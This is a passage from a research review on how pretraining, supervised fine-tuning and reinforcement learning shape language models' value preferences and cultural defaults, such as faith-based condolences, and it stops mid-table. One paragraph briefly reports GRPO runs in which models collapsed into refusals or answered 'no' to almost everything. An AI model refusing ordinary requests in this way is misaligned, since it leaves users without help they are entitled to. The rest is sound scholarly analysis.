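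Whether later training can undo a preference depends on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. They trained 11 copies of a Llama model on different mixtures of the two parties' answers, so that the copies ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture made every copy balanced. DPO on an even mixture left each copy close to where it had been, and some sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture.

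The experiment shows that SFT can erase preferences learned in an earlier round of SFT on the same questions. Preferences learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining might be harder to erase, and there is some evidence that models revert toward pretrained behavior under further training.

### Why a disposition can fade without opposition

A model can also lose a disposition when nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicts it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a Llama model whose midtraining included 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of either programming or general assistance, such as answering questions and summarizing.

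On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the model scored 60.2 percent before fine-tuning, 35.7 percent after fine-tuning on the general examples, and 65.2 percent after fine-tuning on the programming examples. The increase from 60.2 to 65.2 percent is within the margin of error. The test has only 30 questions in English, and a language model graded the answers. Some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model writes, since a brief, direct answer has less room to mention an animal's interests.

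Even so, this is probably the closest parallel to a community's preferred response. A model might express concern for animals without being asked, just as it might offer a mourner a blessing. A condolence is also much more like general assistance than like programming. If the result carries over, ordinary chat training could make faith-based condolences rarer even if none of its examples mentions grief or religion.

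### How far the results are compatible

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues claim that SFT matters more than the preference optimization that follows it. They start with finished base models and leave the effect of pretraining to future work, so the paper does not show that SFT matters more than pretraining. Their claim is compatible with everything in *Alignment Pretraining*.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how closely the fine-tuning data matched the behavior that researchers measured. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers on contested topics, so models fine-tuned on them learned stances on those topics directly. The effects of pretraining were easier to see in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the fine-tuning data had little to do with AI systems seeking power, and in the work on belief bias, which ordinary instruction data seldom concerns. Liu and colleagues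 found a similar pattern within one experiment, where fine-tuning shifted answers less on survey questions that the training data did not cover. The animal-compassion result is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation, because that disposition faded without any obvious overlap with the fine-tuning data.

Another part of the explanation may be that pretraining and SFT affect different things. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared the internal activity of base and post-trained models and found that post-training mostly preserves how a model represents a text but changes how it uses that representation to answer. On this account, the corpus largely determines which distinctions a model can draw, and SFT determines which of them show up in its replies. The separation is not complete, since in some models, including a reasoning version of Olmo 3, less of the information was available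 at the point where the model answers.

Earlier training can also leave traces that a simple test of opinions would miss. Liu and colleagues compared models that had reached Republican preferences by different routes. Trying to override the preference while the model was answering flipped 10 percent of answers if the model had been balanced after its first stage, but only 2 percent if it had leaned Republican from the start. The second group may also have had more extreme preferences. This result, like Lu and colleagues' findings on refusals, suggests that two models can give the same answers now but respond differently to further training.

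For the grieving user, the default reply probably depends heavily on whether the SFT data contains condolences. Suppose it contains 2,000, of which ten draw on faith. A model that matched this data would give a faith-based reply 0.5 percent of the time, whether its base model had done so 2 or 20 percent of the time. A developer could add religious text to the corpus, see the base model improve, and find no difference in the finished assistant. If the SFT data contains no condolences, the base model's habits are more likely to persist, though general chat training may still weaken them.

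That makes SFT a promising stage for changing a default, but the opinions in these experiments were easy to instill. Any large corpus contains many arguments for and against immigration, so SFT only had to make the model express one side more often, not teach it something new.

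## Whether the missing responses are absent or only not the default

If a model has never learned to write the responses a community prefers, they may be harder to bring out than opinions on immigration. Researchers can test whether a model has learned them by simply asking it for varied responses. If the missing ones appear, the model could already write them. Such requests often bring out broad differences in values. The evidence for particular communities is much weaker, because researchers have mostly scored the responses with an AI judge or against survey majorities, without asking community members what they think of them.

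### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues compared the replies people prefer with the replies models give. They surveyed 3,000 adults in each of five countries, recruited by the polling company YouGov to match the national population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or "What are some productivity hacks?", and chose one of four short replies to each.

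One of the four was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For the other three, the researchers asked the same model for different perspectives on a dimension of values, then picked one reply from each end and a balanced one. For 70 percent of the prompts, they used one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favor tolerance, environmental protection and a say in political decisions.

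Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models were secular-rational and self-expressive, while people varied much more widely. Forty-one percent of people scored, on both dimensions, at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on that dimension.

This doesn't mean that the models failed the other 59 percent. The scores leave out every case in which a person chose Llama's default reply, because the default usually leaned toward self-expression and so gave that side two of the four options. Americans chose the default 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent, compared with 25 percent if they had picked at random. But leaving out these choices makes the scores noisy. Each person saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, so a typical American's score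 is based on fewer than three choices per dimension, and some of the spread among people must be chance. The models are also old by now (Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the newest).

### Asking one model for a varied set

Whether a model ever produces the other kind of reply matters more for fine-tuning than where its average lies. Zhang and colleagues drew four replies to each prompt, usually the most that labelers compare, and checked whether any expressed a given value. Averaged over the models, four ordinary samples included a traditional reply 15 percent of the time and a survival reply 30 percent of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably increase these rates.

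A rate of 15 percent corresponds to a p of about 0.04 under the four-sample formula, 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and a rate of 30 percent to about 0.085. This assumes that the draws are independent and that all prompts have the same p, which they surely don't. A reply to "Help me talk to my mom" can express traditional values more easily than a reply to "Who were the Normans?" In the most uneven case, 15 percent of prompts might always get a traditional reply and the rest never. The average p would then be 0.15, but training would have no traditional replies to reinforce on most prompts.

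When rates are this low, the judge's mistakes also matter. If GPT-4o wrongly labeled 2 percent of replies as traditional, about 8 percent of the sets would seem to include a traditional reply even if none did.

The team then tried negatively correlated sampling, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." These sets included a traditional reply 60 percent of the time and a survival reply 53 percent of the time, although the instruction mentions neither. Four independent samples would include a traditional reply that often only if each had about a 20 percent chance of being traditional. A developer could instead draw more independent samples, but if that chance is 4 percent, they would need about 74 to be 95 percent sure of getting at least one traditional reply, which is too many for a labeler to compare.

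### What models learn from each kind of set

To test whether the extra variety helps training, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people talked to chatbots, often about their values. They made three versions with candidate responses from different sources. The first used independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the second kept PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third used sets that Llama 3.3 70B wrote in a single output when asked for diverse values. In every version, GPT-4o picked the candidate that best expressed a target value.

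They adapted two Llama chat models to these choices in four ways: by putting ten examples in the prompt, by SFT, and by DPO or GRPO after SFT. GPT-4o then compared the adapted model's replies with the original model's on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50 percent means that nothing changed. These are the win rates for the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, when the target was traditional values:

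| Method | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, varied sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| SFT | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

Fine-tuning on varied sets gave win rates between 70 and 88 percent for traditional and survival values, which fits Zhang and colleagues' summary of a rise from near chance to around 70 to 90 percent. But for secular-rational values, which the models already favored, win rates were only 55 to 70 percent. Using 21 models instead of one helped a little with traditional and survival values, but far less than asking one model for variety, presumably because all 21 favor the same values.

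The GRPO results need more careful reading than the others because the KL penalty varied between runs. The team adjusted it for each run because, with a weak penalty, some models collapsed into refusals or answered "no" to almost everything. As a result, several runs on independent samples had a stronger penalty than the matching runs on varied sets, which would limit how far training could change the model. The comparison for traditional values is fair, since both runs that used Llama's own replies had the same penalty (β = 0.05). The win rate still rose from 61.6 percent with independent samples to 79.4 percent with varied sets.

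The table is good evidence for the hidden-response view. In its last column, Llama 3.3 70B learned from its own replies, and GPT-4o only chose among them. Ordinary fine-tuning worked in that case without any change to the pretraining corpus, as the view predicts.

However, GPT-4o both chose the training examples and graded the results, so a high win rate shows that the model writes replies GPT-4o considers more traditional. But people with traditional values might not like those replies. GPT-4o also acted like a group of raters who all want the same thing, whereas real raters disagree, and pooling their choices could still make traditional replies less likely. Every model in the study had already been post-trained, so the results cannot show whether the secular default came from the corpus or from post-training.

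Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study disagreement directly. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four candidates come from a single request for replies that reflect diverse values, and the fourth is the default reply. All annotators needed some English, so the data may not represent people in places where nobody speaks it. Llama also wrote every candidate, so annotators could not choose a reply that Llama would never write.

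### Base models and their post-trained versions

Researchers can separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Sorensen and colleagues did this in *Position* with multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. They measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from people's using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they diverge.

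| Model | Japan: base → post-trained | Germany: base → post-trained | United States: base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 |

Post-training moved all three models' answers away from those of all three countries. These results don't support the conclusion that the base models had learned Japanese opinions and that post-training hid them. The Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart, so a sample of Americans would have matched Japan better than any of these base models did. The base models were also about as close to Japan as to the United States, although they were surely trained on far more American text. A base model can score fairly well here by spreading its answers out, as a population does, even if it hasn't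 learned which answers a particular population favors.

Newer models show the same narrowing. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, most of which consist of human answers. The post-trained version was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons.

The range of responses a base model gives depends heavily on the prompt. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, base models given only a task description produced about 6 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, while their post-trained versions produced 12. With three examples added, the base models produced 44 and the post-trained ones 21. A researcher who prompts a base model without examples could therefore easily conclude that a response is absent when it isn't.

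Post-training does not seem to remove this range permanently. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned models on many different answers to the same task to teach them to match the whole distribution. Models that started from post-trained weights matched human answers on new datasets as well as those that started from the base model, and were almost as good at producing distinct outputs.

Lake and colleagues argue that fine-tuning removes little of value. They compared answers from Llama 2 7B and its chat version, using GPT-4 to rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer already covered. Base answers that contained something the chat answer lacked mostly got low helpfulness ratings.

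However, a judge of general helpfulness may well give a low rating to a blessing the user didn't ask for, and if such blessings then disappeared, that would count as quality control.

### Whether post-training makes models harder to steer

A narrow default does less harm if users can easily override it. *Spectrum Tuning* tests this by putting examples in the prompt, such as some of one person's answers to the World Values Survey, and having the model predict the next one. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On the World Values Survey, the drop was only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The larger change was in the probability given to the person's actual answer, which was far lower in the post-trained Gemma and Qwen models.

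In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately caused a loss of steerability to study it. Each of their questions describes an everyday decision with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model to prefer one end.

With SFT, the models chose that end on nearly all new questions after training on a small fraction of the data. They also got steadily worse at taking the opposite perspective when explicitly prompted to, even on questions about work and family, which the training data left out. RLHF and DPO had similar effects. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model helps make a rare response common, but it also made this decline worse.

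Dierking and colleagues also looked at why the models stopped following the instruction. In most failures, the model could no longer tell which action fit the requested perspective, rather than recognizing it and refusing to choose it. The researchers then trained the Llama model further, using only questions about which action fits which perspective. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 percent, and the model largely kept its new default.

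Such a fast recovery suggests that the one-sided training had blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it. Some of the recovery may come from practice, though, because the recognition questions were worded much like the steering prompts. The setup is also more extreme than commercial post-training, which combines many goals and seldom pushes a single value so hard.

Results from a more ordinary series of post-training stages are mixed. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which presents a method for steering models toward honesty through their internal representations, measured steerability at each stage of Olmo 3. The chat version's score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.3 at the end. The reasoning version's score dropped from 4.2 to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. The base model scored zero, possibly because it doesn't follow instructions. All these scores are low, and steering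 a model toward honesty may have little in common with asking it to speak as a member of a community.

### Recovering a group's opinions from a base model

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, try to extract a group's opinions from a base model without any survey data from that group. They start with a list of survey questions and a random guess at the group's answer to each. They then revise the guesses repeatedly, mostly accepting changes that make each answer easier for the base model to predict from all the others. They assume that a group's position on one issue limits its likely positions on related ones. The final answers go into a post-trained model's prompt as examples, and that model predicts the group's answers to new questions.

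The results are impressive on average. Across 13 countries, Llama 3.1 70B predicted the most common answer 71.7 percent of the time with the inferred examples and 71.2 percent of the time with real survey answers as examples. When the prompt only named the country, accuracy was about eight points lower. Examples that were equally accurate but inconsistent with one another did no better than the name alone. So the base model contains a good deal of information about national majorities, and naming the country fails to bring all of it out. (Some of that information may come from published reports of the same surveys.)

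The method raised accuracy substantially for Turkey and Jordan but not significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy fell for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results to some groups being underrepresented in the pretraining data, which fits the corpus view. This is a plausible explanation for Nigeria, but Britain was also among the three countries with the lowest accuracy, and the pretraining data is unlikely to lack text about Britain.

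For these three countries, the team added human answers to the four questions on which the model was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70 percent, compared with 42 percent when the four questions were chosen at random. Four survey answers cannot teach a model much about Nigeria, so it is more likely that the search had settled on a consistent but wrong set of answers and the human answers moved it to a better one. If so, the model already had the relevant knowledge, but searching for consistent answers was not enough to find it.

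### Members or stereotypes

The main worry about evidence from prompting is that a model may reproduce an outsider's picture of a community, such as one of the Amish taken from tourist guides. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can produce exaggerated differences between groups that surveys do not find.

Scores based on majority answers cannot rule out that a model exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another agree with a statement. A model that always agrees when answering as the first group and always disagrees when answering as the second gets a perfect score, even though it has turned a 10-point difference into a 100-point one.

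Comparisons with real people suggest that a label alone is a poor guide to a group's responses. The eight-point gap for countries is one sign of this. On open-ended political questions, Mahbub and colleagues found that a model already represented Democrats well when the prompt only named the party, but represented Republicans and independents significantly better once it had examples. Individuals are harder to predict than majorities. In *Spectrum Tuning*, the base models predicted only about 42 percent of a person's next World Values Survey answers after seeing up to about 20 earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) on how language models that replace human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten the differences within them.

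A request for diverse values avoids part of the problem because it gives the model no label to respond to. The five-country survey is also somewhat reassuring, because Llama wrote all the traditional replies and many people chose them. But those people were judging replies to prompts they hadn't written, and all four options came from the same model. In a smaller preliminary study, with about 200 people per country, participants wrote the replies they would have liked to see. The researchers used these to decide which dimensions of values to test, but didn't compare them with Llama's replies. A more convincing test would ask members of a community to choose between a model's reply and one written by another member, without telling them which was which.

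The study also uses "traditional" broadly, to include religion, family duty, respect for authority and national pride. A condolence that urges someone to lean on their family could count as traditional whether or not it suited a Catholic or a Hindu mourner.

### Prompting in another language

A prompt written in a community's language can also change the response without naming the community. Zhang and colleagues found that models mostly expressed secular-rational and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, with somewhat more variation than in English. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values. When asked in English for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement. When asked in Hindi, it wrote about free access, accuracy and saving time.

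The Hindi version was also plainer and more repetitive, so some of the shift may reflect weaker writing. A judge comparing two texts for self-expression may rate one lower because it has less content.

Even if the shift is real, it may not help the people it appears to suit, because the Indian participants' preferences were about as mixed as those in the other countries. A religious Indian who writes in English would still get the secular default, and a secular one who writes in Hindi might get a more traditional reply than they wanted. Language could be more useful for producing varied replies for people to choose from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could do this by translating text between languages, but they have not tried it.

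## What fine-tuning can add to a base model

Better prompts and more varied candidates help only with responses that a model can already write. Whether fine-tuning can do more depends on where the training text comes from. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can supply responses that the model would never have produced. So far, though, SFT has been more reliable at changing the opinions a model expresses than at teaching it facts about a community.

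### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have mostly studied the limits of reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, where a program can check thousands of answers. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The chance of passing a problem follows the same formula as the chance of seeing a faith-based reply among k samples. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all within a realistic number of samples.

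*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the starting models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems before training than after it when allowed 128 attempts at each. During another training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The paper concludes that current reinforcement learning makes a model find correct answers more often but does not give it new ways of reasoning.

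A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked some of the solutions by hand. The starting model solved 25 of the hardest problems in a set of school-level word problems, and 24 of those had at least one sound solution. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this comparison covered only two problems.

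In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) recorded which questions each model solved at least once instead of tracking averages. They drew between 256 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the test.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
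| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes must be luck, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one batch of samples and not the next. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain the last two rows, where the two numbers are close, but not the first.

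The losses are small compared with the gains in reliability. On a set of graph-coloring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model was right 96 percent of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12 percent for its starting model. Both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL answered 28 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt, and its starting model answered 4 percent correctly. But with 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 40 percent and ProRL only 30 percent.

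ProRL is also the best-known evidence that training can extend a model. Its developers ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, and reported large gains on puzzles that the starting model handled badly. They argue that training seems unable to extend a model only in areas the model had already learned well, such as mathematics. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested it on such puzzles and plotted results for 15 tasks. When both models were given the largest number of attempts, ProRL kept its lead on three tasks, while the starting model caught up on nine and overtook ProRL on the other three.

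(The "base model" in these comparisons is whatever model reinforcement learning started from. ProRL's had already gone through SFT on another model's solutions, so its limits are not necessarily those of its pretraining corpus.)

### Why gains and losses occur together

Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that during ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times at the start, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The paper attributes the losses to training on problems the model can already solve.

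If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is roughly one in eight, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot meaningfully raise pass@256 and can only concentrate the model's output on the solutions it samples most. In one run, continuing from the 5th pass through the data to the 20th raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 percent but cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

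Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. The model would have learned nothing from a batch of failures that each earned zero. Their method instead gave every failure a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so training lowered the probability of the wrong answers the model had sampled and left more for other answers. This search is imprecise because the penalties don't indicate which answer is right.

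One training method puts most of its weight on unsolved problems. The model trained with it matched or beat the starting model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The difference was less than half a percentage point on three of them and ten points, or three problems out of 30, on the fourth.

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. The more uneven the original data had been, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Training on mostly rare digits helped at first, but the network gradually forgot the common ones. Similarly, a language model that trained only on hard mathematics problems became steadily better at problems it had never solved and worse at easy ones. In both cases, an average over all the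 digits or problems would hide the gains on the rare or hard ones.

### How much the corpus has to contain

None of these experiments varied a language model's pretraining data, but Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models (100 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems. The problems used the same kinds of calculation in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting was rare in the pretraining data, where it appeared only in its simplest problems. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of problems from the common setting and the rare one.

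Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skill over to the rare setting when that setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. At 1 percent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 steps, although the model had seen only the simplest kind of problem in that setting. Pass@128 improved by as much as 60 percentage points.

This experiment comes closest to the question of rare communities, and its result favors the corpus view. But the 1 percent figure may not be a general threshold. A small model trained only on arithmetic has very little related text to learn from, whereas a model trained on the web could draw on one religion's condolences to write another's. The amount of text matters as well as the share. One percent of this corpus was 100 million tokens, and 0.1 percent of a four-trillion-token corpus would be 40 times as much.

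In a related experiment, the same team pretrained models on problems with up to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, also improved their results on problems with 15 to 20 steps. Reinforcement learning on easier problems raised pass@1 but not pass@128. They recommend training on tasks that a model fails in a single attempt but solves when given many. A faith-based condolence that appears 2 percent of the time fits that description well.

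### Why mathematics is an imperfect guide

Most of the responses discussed so far are already within the model's abilities by the standards of this dispute. A reply with a probability of 2 percent has a 99.4 percent chance of appearing at least once in 256 samples. Both sides agree that reinforcement learning can make such a reply common, as it did with graph coloring. Their disagreement matters for much rarer replies, such as one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which has only about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing in 256 samples.

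A model can give a response low probability for different reasons. It usually fails a mathematics problem because one of many steps goes wrong. It may rarely offer a blessing because most writers in its training data did not offer one, even though it can write a good one. Nguyen and colleagues treat rarity in the training data and difficulty for the model as the same thing. That is reasonable for handwritten digits, but it may make rare condolences look harder to reach than they are.

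In other ways, mathematics makes the problem look easier. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of the sampled answers is correct, so a model can lose nine out of ten solution methods and keep the same score. If researchers scored condolences this way, a model that always gave a kind secular reply would pass every time, and the score would not show that religious replies had disappeared. Wu and colleagues point out that concentrating on one answer is useful when only one is correct. But several condolences can be right, so concentrating on one could remove the reply a particular mourner wanted.

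*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) distinguishes between preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more reliable and discovering new ones, and argues that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly does the second. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, but the distinction also applies to preferred responses. To serve a small community, fine-tuning has to preserve or discover the responses its members prefer. Making the most reliable responses more reliable will usually favor other groups.

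There is no program to check whether a rare response is one the person would prefer. If a model writes 10,000 replies to a mourner and a reward model picks the one it scores highest, that reply may be an eloquent prayer from the wrong tradition. Searching harder for rare responses makes such errors more likely.

### Learning from text that someone else wrote

SFT trains the model on supplied answers, so the model doesn't have to find them by sampling. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same 103,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO. They drew 256 answers to each test question. Across six benchmarks, the SFT model gained 101 questions and lost 50 relative to the starting model, with no net loss on any benchmark. The DAPO model had a net loss on four.

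On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO scored 40.8 percent with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, SFT scored 66.9 percent, the starting model 63.2 percent and DAPO 55.2 percent. A developer who measured only the first answer would therefore have chosen DAPO, even though it narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

Yue and colleagues found a larger gain from distillation, which means training a model on the worked solutions of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its starting model at every value of k. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation can give a model methods it did not have.

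Fine-tuning also moves some models further from their starting point than others. Nguyen and colleagues approximated several fine-tuned models by assuming that each small parameter change affected the output as it would have at the start of training. The approximation was nearly exact for four models trained with reinforcement learning, with a KL divergence of at most 0.125. It was very inaccurate for two models trained with supervised fine-tuning, with divergences of 12.7 and 17.9. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports the related result that reinforcement learning improved arithmetic by changing the model's outputs, not its internal representation of errors.

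These publicly released models were trained on different data, so the gap is not due to the method alone. An SFT model trained on long solutions from a much stronger model has a lot of new text to learn. SFT on replies very similar to the model's own would presumably change it much less.

Fine-tuning a model to give the responses a small community prefers requires good examples, which are hard to find. A stronger model can supply plenty of mathematics solutions, but if it learned from a similar corpus, the condolences it writes for that community may contain the same mistakes as those of the model being fine-tuned. If no model can write suitable examples, the community's members have to write them.

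### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Surveys are a cheaper source of human answers, and models learn from them quickly. *Aligned but Flattened* fine-tuned six chat models on World Values Survey answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. Each prompt described a person by traits such as country, age, sex and education, and the model learned to give that person's answers. The test used other respondents but the same survey topics.

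Fine-tuning moved all six models' answers closer to people's real answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. But it also made their answers vary much less with the person they were supposed to represent. The study scores diversity by how much answers differ between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 after it. One version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5, so it gave practically the same answer whatever person the prompt described.

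The study attributes this to anchoring on the majority. People used an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models used between 1.06 and 1.71. But 3 of the 12 fine-tuned versions still gave the most common human answer less than 50 percent of the time, which was the rate among people, so some models must have settled on a different answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents said "somewhat," but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "not very much" every time.

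SFT, like pretraining, trains a model to match the proportions of answers in its data, so fine-tuning on mixed answers does not have to eliminate the less common ones. But if the model then always gives its most probable answer, the less common answers disappear even though the model has learned about them. Some of the loss could come from this step, and sampling the answers would reduce it. Objectives such as the one in *Spectrum Tuning* could also help.

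Fine-tuning on the groups that a model represents worst can leave other groups as the worst represented. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared three models with survey data for 63 groups, defined by country, sex, age and education. They then fine-tuned on the five groups with the worst match, using fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For Bielik, a Polish model, the mismatch fell by 16.8 percent, and all five target groups improved. The groups it represented worst were older Americans before training and older Chinese people afterward.

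The change was so quick that the examples probably shifted the model toward opinions it could already express, and so away from other people's, rather than teaching it a culture from scratch. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that models could often describe how a group's opinions were distributed but failed to reproduce that distribution when answering as its members. Survey fine-tuning may narrow that gap.

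### How much cultural material the training data contains

*The Culture Funnel* examines the data developers use at each stage of training. Sahu and colleagues had a language model label 5.6 million items from public datasets as cultural or not. Their broad definition covers facts, social norms, preferences and biases, as well as things such as food, holidays and names.

| Dataset | Use | Text labeled | Share labeled cultural |
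|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | Whole documents | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | Prompts | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference optimization | Prompts | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | SFT for reasoning | Prompts | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | SFT, written by a multilingual community | Prompts | 68% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI systems | Users' messages | 24% |

The overall drop from pretraining to the later stages is large, but less steady than they describe, since the share is higher in UltraFeedback than in Dolci. The 65 percent figure is also not the share in the data that a model trained on CulturaX would receive, because the team sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, which gave Amharic the same weight as German.

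Labeling only the prompts can also miss cultural responses. Sahu and colleagues assume that a cultural prompt will get a cultural response, but a prompt with no cultural content can get one too. The method would miss a traditional blessing written in response to "I'm struggling with a loss" because the prompt contains nothing cultural. A web page also has much more room for a cultural reference than a one-line question does.

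Labeling only the prompts probably doesn't explain the whole drop in cultural share from CulturaX to Dolci, because the Aya Dataset's label also depends only on prompts and its share is as high as CulturaX's. The difference seems to come mainly from who wrote the prompts and what they were for. Mathematics accounts for about 42 percent of the labeled Dolci examples and almost none of CulturaX. The cultural share of real user conversations is about twice that of Dolci, so this SFT dataset underrepresents cultural topics even relative to what users ask about.

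The labels are rough. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For English, the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.27. Labels this rough can distinguish 65 percent from 1 percent, but probably not 12 percent from 18 percent.

### Selecting cultural examples and labeling them

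Sahu and colleagues then tested whether the labels could improve a model. They translated 50,000 of Dolci's English prompts into 66 other languages, which gave them 3.1 million examples, and ran two experiments with small multilingual models.

In one experiment, the team took Tiny Aya Global, which had already been through post-training, and fine-tuned it further on the 15 percent of examples with a cultural label. In the other, they trained the base version, Tiny Aya Base, on all the examples, with and without markers. The markers are short labels for features such as topic, place and type of cultural content. The team attached them to prompts and responses and removed many at random so that the model would learn to work without them.

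NormAd tests whether a model can judge social behavior by a country's norms, and BLEnD tests everyday cultural knowledge. The last column is a multilingual mathematics test.

| Model and training | NormAd | BLEnD | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 70.8 | 32.8 | 60.1 |
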